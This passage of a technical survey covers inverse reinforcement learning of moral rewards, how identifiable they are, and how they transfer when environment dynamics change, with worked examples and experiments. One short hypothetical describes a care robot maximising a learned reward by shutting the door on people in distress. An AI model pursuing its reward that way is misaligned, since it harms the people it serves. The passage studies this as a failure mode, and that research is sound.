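The learner fits r and V together, and V can be wrong. One theorem assumes that some reward expresses the viewer's preferences over whole futures, and that the viewer prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, if r and V together match all the viewer's preferences between clips, r correctly expresses the viewer's preferences over whole futures. The viewer's beliefs then only add the same constant to r at every step, which makes no difference in the endless, undiscounted tasks that the theorem covers.

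The experiment tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the walls were solid and the other that the robot could pass through them. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the viewer's expectations then cancelled out. Both simulated people followed the learner's model of human choice exactly, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with real people.

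Another theory of how people judge clips is that they compare each action with the best one available, given what they believe about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy show that their own method fails, along with the alternatives, if people judge this way and their beliefs are wrong. In the treasure example, a viewer who thinks the grid wraps around would approve of moving left at the left edge. The learner would mistake this approval for a reward, and the robot would keep walking into the wall.

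## Proofs of when a learned moral reward does carry over

A learned reward can fail in a new environment because many rewards explain the same behaviour in the old one. A designer can narrow them down by restricting the form of the reward, or by observing experts who act on the same reward under different transition probabilities. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, each approach yields a reward that produces the right behaviour in other environments.

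### Rewards on states only

A common restriction is that the expert's reward depends only on the state each step leads to. This rules out the rival reward that swapped the porter's good and bad outcomes. Waiting and pushing can both end in a harmless delivery. If that outcome were worth 7 instead of 10, waiting would be worth 6.3 and pushing would still be worth 8.5, so the porter would usually push.

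If the porter sometimes turns back, the learner can work out every reward. Let an undelivered parcel be worth 0. Once the path is clear, delivering is worth 10 more than turning back, so a harmless delivery is worth 10. Waiting is worth 9 more than turning back, which is 0.9 × 10, so a clear path has no value in itself. Pushing is worth 8.5 more than turning back, so the reward y for a delivery with an injury satisfies 0.5 × 10 + 0.5y = 8.5, which gives y = 7. But the learner has to see bad choices often enough to measure how bad they are, and with β = 4, the porter would turn back from a bystander less than once in a quadrillion meetings.

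Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general condition for identifying the reward of an expert who gets a bonus for unpredictability. They call two states linked if, from some earlier state, the expert has actions that can lead to each. In an environment without chance, a reward on states is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The same holds in an environment with chance if the expert has enough different actions in each state. If the porter cannot avoid meeting the bystander, for example, the learner cannot find out how much the porter minds being near people. This gap is harmless in the same building, but a robot using the learned reward elsewhere may have to choose between an empty corridor and a crowded one.

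Whether it is acceptable to restrict the reward to states depends on the expert's morality. The restriction does little harm if the expert judges only outcomes and the states record them. If the expert thinks lying is wrong in itself, there may be no reward on states that fits that morality, as in the example of the robot that reported on doors.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a looser restriction, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists and the learner only has to find the weights. For a moral reward, the features might be deliveries, injuries and lies. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, observing two experts was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, but was enough to identify a reward built from three known features.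 If the designer leaves a morally relevant feature off the list, the learner cannot find its weight.

### Experts in two environments

Suppose a second porter has the same values as the first but works in wide corridors, where p = 0.2, and pushes 83% of the time. The learner can infer from how often each porter pushes that pushing is worth 0.5 less than waiting in the narrow corridors and 0.4 more in the wide ones. Raising the injury rate by 0.3 therefore lowers the value of pushing by 0.9, so an injury lowers the reward by 3. The swapped reward no longer fits, because it would make pushing more attractive where injuries are more common.

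Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues prove when such comparisons identify a reward on states and actions. They start from a single expert, whose behaviour fits every reward of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability, and v(s) is the total value, bonus included, that the expert expects from s onwards. The learner can observe π but not v, and any choice of v gives a reward that fits π. With n states, there are n unknown numbers, one value of v for each state.

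A second expert in another environment has the same R but a different P, π and v. Setting the two formulas for R equal gives one equation for every state and action, with 2n unknowns in total. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

rank of the matrix with rows [I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a)] for every action a = 2n − 1.

P₁(a) and P₂(a) are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action a, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations. It is always below 2n because adding a constant to every reward changes neither expert's behaviour. When the rank is 2n − 1, that constant is the only thing the learner doesn't know. Cao and colleagues proved that an equivalent condition is sufficient, and Rolland and colleagues turned it into this test and proved that it is also necessary.

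The condition is often easy to meet. It held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tested, and in a grid world where moves went wrong at two different rates. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one discounts the future more than the other.

But both experts must have the same R(s, a), which is stricter than having the same values. If the states don't record injuries, the average reward for pushing is 8.5 in the narrow corridors and 9.4 in the wide ones, so the two porters have different R(s, a) even though they care equally about injuries. The theorem applies to them only if the designer includes injuries in the state.

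Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner cannot fully recover the reward, however many experts it observes, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the rest of the state and of the expert's actions. For example, a porter's conduct cannot show how much the porter dislikes rain. This need not matter, because a robot that also cannot affect the rain has no use for the information. Rolland and colleagues also prove that every reward that fits two observed experts works in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the reward down further. In a grid with random wind, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to learn a reward that worked under any other pattern. But if the robot gains control over something the experts could not influence, such as how crowded a corridor gets, the missing part of the reward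 may start to matter.

### When two environments are too similar

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of how the experts behave. Suppose the second porter works where p = 0.49 instead of 0.2. That porter waits 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the porter at p = 0.5. If the learner estimates from its sample that the second porter waits 89% of the time, pushing seems to be worth less in the slightly safer building, and the learner concludes that an injury is 2.3 points better than a harmless push. An error of the same size at p = 0.2 would only change the estimated penalty from 3 to 2.9. Cao and colleagues warned that their result would be unstable when the equations are nearly redundant.

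*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a learned reward can transfer, using an example with two states and two actions. The states can represent a patient who is either safe, which earns 1 at each step, or in danger, which earns 0. In the first environment, the patient is in danger at the next step with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action raises it by a small amount b when the patient is already in danger. The learner recovers the true reward with its sign flipped, which penalises safety.

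The flipped reward fits the first expert perfectly because that expert's actions make no difference, so a kind expert and a cruel one would both act at random. The flipped reward also fits the second expert almost perfectly when b is small, even though the rank condition holds for every b above zero.

In a third environment, a safe patient stays safe, and the agent can choose whether to rescue a patient who is in danger. An agent trained on the flipped reward has a regret of about 4.81, when permanent safety is worth 10. It rescues the patient with a probability of only 4% at each step, compared with 79% under the true reward. (The paper's formula for the third environment seems to contain a misprint. As printed it gives a regret of about 1.14, while the version described here gives 4.81.)

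Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes. In each environment, the changes to R that leave behaviour the same form a subspace of the space of all possible rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. The smallest principal angle between two such subspaces is always zero, because both contain the constant shifts. The second, θ₂, shows how close the learner is to missing some other change in both environments. The rank condition requires only that θ₂ be above zero. In the example with the patient, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees when b = 0.01 and about 36 degrees when b = 0.75, its highest possible value. The large gap between 0.75 and 0.25 contributes nothing to θ₂, because it is the same for every action.

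Their main theorem covers two experts. Suppose that, under the learned reward, neither expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible value by more than δ. Then the regret in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

δ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are positive numbers that depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the experts' behaviour. Raising b from 0.01 to 0.75 cuts the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) from about 98,000 to about 11. Experiments in a small windy grid world agreed with the theorem. Rewards learned from two experts transferred better to new conditions when the experts' environments had a larger second angle, although good transfer took a great many demonstrations.

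The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For the usual bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2M/((1 − γ)λ)), where M is the size of the largest possible reward. If γ is 0.9 and M equals λ, this factor alone is almost half a billion. It grows as λ shrinks, so the more consistently good the experts are, the weaker the guarantee. The bound also grows with the inverse square of how often the experts are sure to visit each state. For a moral reward, the rare states are likely to be the ones where somebody is already hurt. If the rarest state becomes ten times rarer, the bound becomes at least a hundred times larger.

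### From one environment to similar ones

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee for a learner that has observed only one expert. The regret in a new environment is at most

(2/η) × max{2δ/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The angle shrinks to zero as the new transition probabilities approach the old ones, so a reward that fits the expert closely should do well in any environment that is similar enough.

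This result differs from the proofs that any change in P, however small, can ruin a learned reward, partly because the proofs allow different kinds of rewards. Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the next state, so a rival reward can redistribute value between an action's outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that depend only on the state and action, so the only rivals come from potential shaping averaged over the old dynamics. They also limit the size of the rewards, which keeps D finite.

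The example of the bystander who stays put shows the effect of the size limit. A potential of −10 made the robot push when one bystander in ten stayed put. With the same learned reward, the robot would still wait if fewer than about one in 21 did. With a potential of −1,000, it would start pushing once one in 1,800 stayed put. If the potential can be any size, no change in P is small enough to be safe.

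The two sets of proofs also measure error differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure lost value in units of the true reward and accept a small loss. Skalse and Abate check whether the best policies stay the same, or measure how much the ranking of policies differs between two rewards, even if the policies hardly differ in value. A reward learned from one expert still cannot transfer exactly to every nearby environment unless the designer restricts the reward further.

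As with any measure of regret, a robot can lose little value and still cause many injuries. This measure also includes the bonus for unpredictability, so a robot that lapses exactly as often as the porter has no regret. At p = 0.5, that robot would push past 12% of bystanders and injure 6%.

A designer may have only one expert, no restriction on the reward and a very different new environment. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, within a bounded set. They note that guarding against the worst reward that fits is hopeless without a size limit, because every policy then has infinite worst-case regret. They apply the average to rewards on states and actions, but a simple version for outcomes shows a moral problem. If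 the learner gives equal weight to every gap between −20 and 20 in the rewards for a harmless push and an injurious one, the average gap is zero. This removes the penalty for injuries, because the learner treats kind and cruel explanations of the porter's behaviour as equally likely.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Learners usually estimate the reward from the expert's behaviour, then train a policy for the new environment as if that estimate were correct. Any error in fitting the expert's behaviour therefore carries directly into the new policy. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) propose a minimax method that does both steps together. It chooses value estimates for the two environments that keep errors small in the equations those values should satisfy, while choosing test functions that reveal those errors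 as much as possible. They prove that small fitting errors from the expert's environment then cancel out to a first approximation, though errors in estimating the transition probabilities remain.

Their bound on the squared error in the new values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, where n₁ is the number of observations from the expert's environment and n₂ is the number from the new one. They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, after changing how patients respond. With 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new environment, the squared error in the estimated value of states fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The better estimates barely improved the decisions, however, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

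The method does not identify which of the rewards that fit is the true one. Hao and colleagues choose one by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In the sepsis experiment, the reference policy was to give no treatment. A similar rule for the porter, that waiting always has a reward of 0, would exclude the shaped reward of −9. But such a rule is a moral judgement. If leaving a sick patient untreated is wrong in itself, giving it a neutral reward in every state also distorts the rewards for all the other actions.

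### Choosing where to observe the expert

If two environments need to differ in the right way, a designer could choose them deliberately. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics and proceeds as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, it shows the expert each of the dynamics in turn and estimates the reward from the demonstrations.
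2. It then calculates the information gain for each of the dynamics. This is high if behaviour there depends strongly on parts of the reward that the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
3. It shows the expert the dynamics with the highest gain, updates its estimate of the reward and returns to step 2.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, after a long enough warm-up, their bound on the worst regret across the listed dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For dynamics not on the list, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

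In an experiment with 100 random mazes, the learner needed 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes to reach the regret that took 100 when it cycled through them. The proof does not cover this version of the learner, which had no warm-up. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing between dynamics gave no advantage when all the available ones gave the same information about the reward.

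The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable place is better than another. Similarly, a designer might learn something from watching a porter whose parcel cannot be delivered, because any care the porter still takes around bystanders cannot be a way of getting the parcel delivered.

For a moral reward, the most informative dynamics will often be those in which the expert's choices determine whether someone gets hurt. A designer cannot ethically set these up with real bystanders. Using a simulator brings back the problem of the shared reward, because people may push past a simulated bystander knowing that nobody is there.

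### What the proofs assume about people

People's behaviour may not fit the learner's model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for experts who achieve less value than the model assumes. With two experts, their algorithm's error δ grows by four times this shortfall, and extra demonstrations do not reduce the added error. A porter who is tired, or wrong about the risk of injury, therefore adds error that remains however many demonstrations the learner sees, and a small angle between the two environments multiplies it.

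The assumption that both experts act on one unchanged reward is harder to relax. Suppose the porter in the narrow corridors still has a penalty of 3 for an injury, but the second porter works in a school with wide corridors, where injuries are rare and people treat them as inexcusable. The penalty there is 10. Pushing is worth 8.5 in the hospital and 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 in the school. A learner that assumes one reward for both has to find rewards x for a harmless push and y for an injurious one such that

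0.5x + 0.5y = 8.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 8.

The only solution is x = 7.67 and y = 9.33. Both porters dislike injuries, but the learner infers that they like them. A robot trained on this reward pushes wherever more than 80% of pushes injure someone, although both porters would wait there.

The learned reward fits both porters perfectly, so the learner gets no warning, but observing a third setting could provide one. If a porter with the hospital's norms works where p = 0.35, pushing is worth 8.95 to that porter, while the learned reward predicts 8.25. Cao and colleagues note that there may be no reward consistent with all the experts, and a designer who finds this should suspect that the experts do not share a reward.

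If the norms differ only because the same push does more damage to a child, recording the severity of each injury can restore a single reward. If the communities instead disagree about how bad the same injury is, the designer could record the community in the state and learn a separate penalty for each, but still wouldn't know from either penalty what the robot should do in a third community.

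## Experiments in simulated worlds

The worst cases in the proofs involve strange rewards, such as one that gives 83.5 for injuring someone. Learners may rarely produce rewards this extreme. To find out what usually happens, an experiment would have to change only the transition probabilities P, keep the moral reward the same, and train a new agent on it. Very few experiments do all of this. Many add new objects or terrain instead of changing P. Others test a frozen policy or use a reward with no moral content.

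### A wrong reward that still worked

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a neural network to predict rewards in a small grid world from images of the grid before and after each step. The agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The training data gave the true reward for each step an expert took, so they were better than the noisy data learners usually get from people.

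The network predicted these rewards accurately, but by the wrong rule. Its output was 0 if a goal block was visible after the step and 1 if none was. This works in the training world because the block disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the rule by editing the images. The output was close to 1 when there was no goal block anywhere, and close to 0 when there were two blocks and the agent stood on one of them.

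They then trained new agents in a grid with goal blocks in both corners. There, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. Agents trained on this output still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, so the wrong values alone were not a reason to reject the learned reward. It presumably still worked because reaching a goal earned more than anything else.

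The results were similar in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. Removing the display made the learned reward noisy, but an agent trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the scores were 712 and 1,746. The learned reward was a poor substitute for the true reward in both versions, but in relative terms it was no worse without the display.

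Both tests changed what was on the screen more than what the agent's actions led to. Michaud and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a change to what actions lead to. If the grid contained an object that removed every goal block, an agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to it and earn nothing under the true reward. A moral version might be a care robot whose learned reward is high whenever nobody in distress is in view. This reward works in a ward where the robot can only help people, but if the robot can also shut the door on them, doing so may earn it the most reward.

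### Treating a written reward as evidence

Three years earlier, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a way for robots to allow for such mistakes in the rewards people write. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into lava when it first encounters it.

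Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that works well in the training world:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward. The training world has no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava heavily explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. To handle this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of possible rewards, scores each step by the least favourable one and takes the route with the best total.

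The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and the designer had never defined a category for lava. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and this method did worse because it is harder to infer the true reward from terrain that the classifier has already labelled.

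Lava is new terrain, so these experiments do not test a change in P, but the method should respond to one. Suppose a designer sets the delivery robot's penalty at 3 with the narrow corridors in mind, where p = 0.5. Any penalty above 2 makes the robot wait there, so true penalties of 3, 10 and 100 explain the designer's choice about equally well. In the wider corridors, where p = 0.2, a robot that treats 3 as the true penalty pushes. A robot that considers penalties of up to 100 waits, because pushing could be worth as little as 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. It starts to push only when p falls below 1%. The designer still has to choose the upper limit, and a limit of 100 has the same effect as a written penalty of 100.

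Caution can also do moral harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. If nobody was hurt in the training world, such a robot might also keep away from an injured person who needs help. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. They assume that designers make simple random errors, and leave tests with real designers to future work.

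### What a learned prohibition contains

A designer who knows the task but not the moral limits on it can try to learn only the limits, a method called inverse constraint learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two bridges, one of which has a lion on it. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter route, across the lion's bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer route. Because the expert avoids the shorter route, the algorithm learns a constraint that prohibits it.

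Prohibitions should arguably carry over to new environments better than penalties do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a constraint rules out a state whatever the transition probabilities are, while a penalty may be too small to keep the agent away. The delivery robot's penalty of 3 has this problem.

The argument assumes that the learner has found the right prohibition. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner usually finds a broader one, which depends on the dynamics P. Suppose that careful drivers on a narrow road never hit a pedestrian standing ahead. Their cars brake at 5 m/s², so a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. No recording of these drivers will show a car 8 metres from the pedestrian at that speed, because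 a collision would then be certain. The drivers avoid this state as strictly as they avoid the collision, so the learner prohibits both.

Engineers call the collisions the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains these and every state from which failure is unavoidable. The proof has two steps:

1. An expert who never fails can never enter the tube. The best policies are therefore the same whether the rule is "never fail" or "never enter the tube", and the expert's behaviour cannot reveal which rule the expert follows.
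2. The learner compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state. Its score for a state is the logarithm of the first frequency divided by the second. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes, which is the whole tube.

The second step assumes that the expert's behaviour is varied enough to cover every safe state. To see what happens without perfect data, Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile and a less agile version of a vehicle driving around a circular obstacle, with demonstrations for about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. The learned prohibitions resembled the tubes they had calculated separately. The less agile vehicle's tube was larger, and the agile vehicle's was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that this is why researchers who worked with agile robots thought the learner finds the failures themselves.

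They did not train any vehicle on another's prohibition, but they reasoned about what would happen. The road example shows the main cases:

| Vehicle | Braking | Stopping distance at 10 m/s | Effect of the rule learned from cars (stay 10 m away at 10 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 10 m/s² | 5 m | Too strict |
| Car | 5 m/s² | 10 m | Correct |
| Van | 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | Too lax as a check on the van's present state |

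The sports car has to slow down earlier than it needs to. The lost time matters little for a parcel service and more for an ambulance. For the van, the effect depends on how the designer uses the rule. At 15 metres and 10 m/s the van can no longer stop in time, but the rule permits this state, so a monitor that checks the van's state against the rule would raise no alarm. A re-optimised van would still be safe, because in this example it can obey the rule at every moment only if it starts braking 20 metres away.

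Qadri and colleagues say that a prohibition learned from a moderately agile vehicle, such as a car, is also too strict for a less agile one, such as a van. This seems wrong if the car can do everything the van can. The car could then safely drive any path that is safe for the van, so no such path enters a state that the car's rule prohibits.

Like the flat reward of 8.5 for pushing, the learned rule combines what matters with an estimate of the consequences of actions. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate prohibition from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every prohibition covers. With the three vehicles above, this leaves a distance of 5 metres at 10 m/s, and adding more agile vehicles would bring the rule closer to "do not hit the pedestrian". They also suggest learning the rule from features that do not depend on the vehicle, such as contact with a person.

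### Prohibitions tested under new dynamics

Other researchers have tested learned prohibitions in new environments, with mixed results. Anwar and colleagues reported that their constraints transferred to agents with different bodies. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it learns into a task reward and a remainder that penalises breaking the rules. It learns the remainder from demonstrations with one object, then reuses it with objects that have different dynamic properties. The new objects change P, but the rules concern handling objects and have no moral content.

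Rules about the order of events seem harder to transfer. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules as temporal logic formulas, like those of Littman and colleagues, and compares its method with others on four tasks. When the researchers moved the learned constraints to new environments, every competing method had a violation rate above 85.9%, except one method on a wiping task. These methods had also struggled in the original environments, so the change of environment does not explain all of the failures.

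*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) comes closest to testing a change in only the dynamics, P. Agents move around a grid with goal cells, which give a reward, and "limited" cells, which they may visit only so often. Its method, CoCoRL, learned from safe demonstrations in a grid where the agent made a random move 20% of the time, then had to find a safe policy in a grid with no random moves. A baseline that imitated the experts matched CoCoRL in the original grid and when the goals changed, but it broke the limits when the dynamics changed. In a simulated road junction, the baseline also became unsafe when the environment changed, while CoCoRL's policies stayed safe.

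CoCoRL succeeded because it accepts a new policy only if the policy's average visits to each kind of cell are a mixture of the averages in the safe demonstrations. If every demonstration stays within a limit on average visits, so does any mixture of them, whatever P is. The drawback is that some new environments may have no policy that qualifies. Removing random moves gives the agent more control, so a test that added them would be harder. A limit on averages also doesn't limit the worst episodes, as the experiments in Craftax showed.

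### The river world

Experiments on explicitly moral agents are rarer. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) first described the river world of deliveries and rescues. Its agent follows rules such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and an order of priority for when the rules conflict. It learns the rules and their order from a judge who tells it what it should have done and why. That paper has no experiments, but *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* built and tested the agent.

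The agent uses its rules to decide its duties and neural networks to carry them out. One network delivers packages, another rescues people, and a third predicts which moves would push someone off a bridge. The rescue network learns from a separate reward, which the agent receives when everyone is out of the water.

In the first version of the world, people fell in at a spot on the lower shore. The trained agent made 536 rescues in 1,000 episodes, and somebody fell in during 537 of them. The thesis then moved the dangerous spot to a bridge. With a frozen rescue network, the agent kept heading for the old spot and made only 99 rescues. After 7,000 episodes of training in the new layout, a new rescue network made 417. (The thesis gives the number of episodes with a fall as 396 for both tests. This is hard to reconcile with 417 rescues and may be a copying error.)

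The rescue reward was the same throughout, so the failure came from the policy. The old network had learned the way to a particular location, which the reward did not specify, and a new network trained on the same reward found the new location. Moving the location changed only where people were likely to fall, which is part of the environment dynamics P, and left the states and actions unchanged. This part of the thesis therefore trains a new agent on an unchanged moral reward after changing only P, and the reward remains valid.

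However, this test is easy because the rescue network only has to save people and has no competing task, such as making deliveries. Moral rewards usually fail when a change in P alters the balance between two of the agent's goals, as it does for the delivery robot.

The thesis's comparison agent does have to strike such a balance. It learns from a single reward that adds up deliveries, rescues and pushes, with a weight calculated by ethical embedding. With a frozen policy, it too failed when the spot moved. A new agent trained with a recalculated weight made 817 out of 817 rescues. In the pair of worlds that differ in which bridge a stationary person stands on, the frozen agent pushed someone 195 times in 1,000 episodes and made only 477 deliveries. After retraining with a new weight, the agent pushed nobody and always delivered. Because the weight was recalculated and the agent retrained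 in both cases, these results do not show whether retraining with the old weight would have been enough.

This agent's habits show how much a policy can depend on P. In one version of the world, it learned where a person was going to fall in, went there early and waited. It made a rescue in all 874 episodes where someone needed one. The thesis treats this as overfitting, meaning the agent learned details of one environment that would not hold in others. But lifeguards also wait where people tend to get into trouble, and we don't consider that a moral fault. The habit becomes harmful only when the dangerous place changes and the agent cannot learn the new one.

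The rule for ending an episode can also affect behaviour. When this agent was one step from the delivery point and someone needed rescuing, it walked around the delivery point instead of across it, probably because a delivery would have ended the episode before it could attempt a rescue. If episodes continued after deliveries, the detour would be pointless. The ending rule is part of the dynamics, so an experimenter who wants to change only one probability has to keep that rule fixed.

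The thesis also tested the reason-based agent, which had learned in a world without chance, in worlds that differed only in how likely a person in the water was to drown at each step. The agent received no further training. In addition to the results at 10% and 30%, the thesis reports 719 rescues in 1,000 trials at 11%. All three results are close to what one would expect from an agent that always reaches the person in two or three steps, so the agent behaved the same way each time even though the outcomes changed.

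There was no matching test of the agent with the single reward. According to the thesis, the algorithm that calculates its weight assumes each action has only one possible result, so it does not apply directly when drowning depends on chance.

### What MoralityGym varies

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) might seem a natural place to test changes in P because it has many moral environments. Its 98 problems are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts or stops it, which kills another person. The agent moves around a grid and can pull levers, push people or, in some problems, sacrifice itself. The scenarios differ in track layout, the number of trolleys and levers, and the actions available. Each has variants with different numbers of humans, animals and robots on the tracks.

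The levers alone determine the trolleys' paths, so no outcome is uncertain. None of the reported experiments tests a change in probabilities.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents in every scenario on the task reward minus 50 times a moral cost, which came from a ranked list of norms. Under a ranking that puts harm to humans first, then animals, then robots, these agents scored 0.935 out of 1 in the simplest lever scenario and 0.786 in a more complex one. Agents trained on the task reward alone scored about 0.04 in both. The same multiplier therefore worked fairly well across layouts. But the states changed along with the layout, and a lower score could mean either that the multiplier was too small or that training had not found the best policy.

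In one scenario that allowed self-sacrifice, a high score is weak evidence of moral skill, because an agent that acted at random scored 0.955, while one trained with a standard method for obeying constraints scored 0.849.

The scoring formula would also behave differently if outcomes were uncertain. It uses large weights that are meant to give higher norms strict priority. With two norms and the suggested settings, the weights are 200 and 1. Suppose the first norm is not to harm anyone by pushing them and the second is to minimise deaths. A push that saves five people adds at most 1 to the weighted total and subtracts 200 times the probability that it harms the person pushed, so it scores higher than not pushing if that probability is below about 0.5%. The penalty is again finite, so the first norm would lose its priority at a low enough risk. This never happens in the present benchmark because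 its pushes have certain results.

### The missing experiment

Outside moral settings, researchers have changed only P, as in the mazes of Villin and colleagues, which contain goals to reach but nobody to harm. Among moral agents, the rescue network is the clearest case of new training on an old reward, but it involved no conflict. The apple gatherers of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues did face a conflict, but the researchers searched for a suitable weight separately in each environment instead of reusing one from another.

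A proper test could use the river world. The experimenter would keep the states, actions, starting positions, discount factor γ and ending rule fixed, and vary the chance that a person in the water drowns at each step and the chance that a collision knocks someone off the bridge. The experimenter would derive the moral reward at one pair of these probabilities and keep it unchanged at all the others. Before training, the experimenter would have to specify which policies are acceptable at each pair. A duty never to risk pushing anyone and a duty to minimise deaths give different lists of acceptable policies, so it would make sense to report results under both.

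Four policies at each pair of values would separate the possible causes of failure:

| Policy | What unacceptable behaviour would mean |
|---|---|
| Best policy under the old reward, calculated exactly | The reward is no longer valid |
| New agent trained on the old reward | Training is at fault, if the calculated policy is acceptable |
| Old agent with its policy frozen | The old policy does not suit the new world, whether or not the reward does |
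| New agent trained on a recalculated reward | Training is at fault, or recalculating the weight is not enough |

A small world is a good place to start, because the exact calculation is possible only there. The probabilities should vary in small steps, because the best policy can change abruptly, as the delivery robot's does at p = 1/3. The results should include the number of people harmed per encounter and the worst episodes as well as the average reward.

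For a learned reward, the expert would give demonstrations at one pair of values and the learner would fit a reward to them. The experimenter should then test several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, because a single wrong reward can do well in a new environment by luck, as in the grid with two goals.

Part of this experiment would need little new work. Training one more agent in the river world with the dangerous bridge, using the old weight of 1.95 instead of the recalculated 2.2, would show whether the higher weight changes the number of people rescued.

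## Experiments with language models trained on moral rewards

A language model becomes an agent when a program passes its output to something that acts on it, such as a payment system or another model. The state is everything the model can read, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. The action is the text it writes next. The transition probabilities P describe how tools, users and other agents are likely to reply.

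Suppose an assistant drafts prescriptions for a doctor who checks every one. If the assistant guesses a dose, the doctor corrects the mistake. If the doctor starts approving drafts unread, the same guess reaches the patient. The assistant's reward is the same, but P has changed.

Most experiments freeze a language model's policy and then test the model in a new situation. Training is expensive, and developers usually release one model for many uses, so they want to know whether its good behaviour carries over without more training. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether the reward stays valid. Even with a frozen policy, however, a language model can read a description of its new situation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested whether a model rewarded for moral conduct in one game would learn a principle that it could apply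 in others.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

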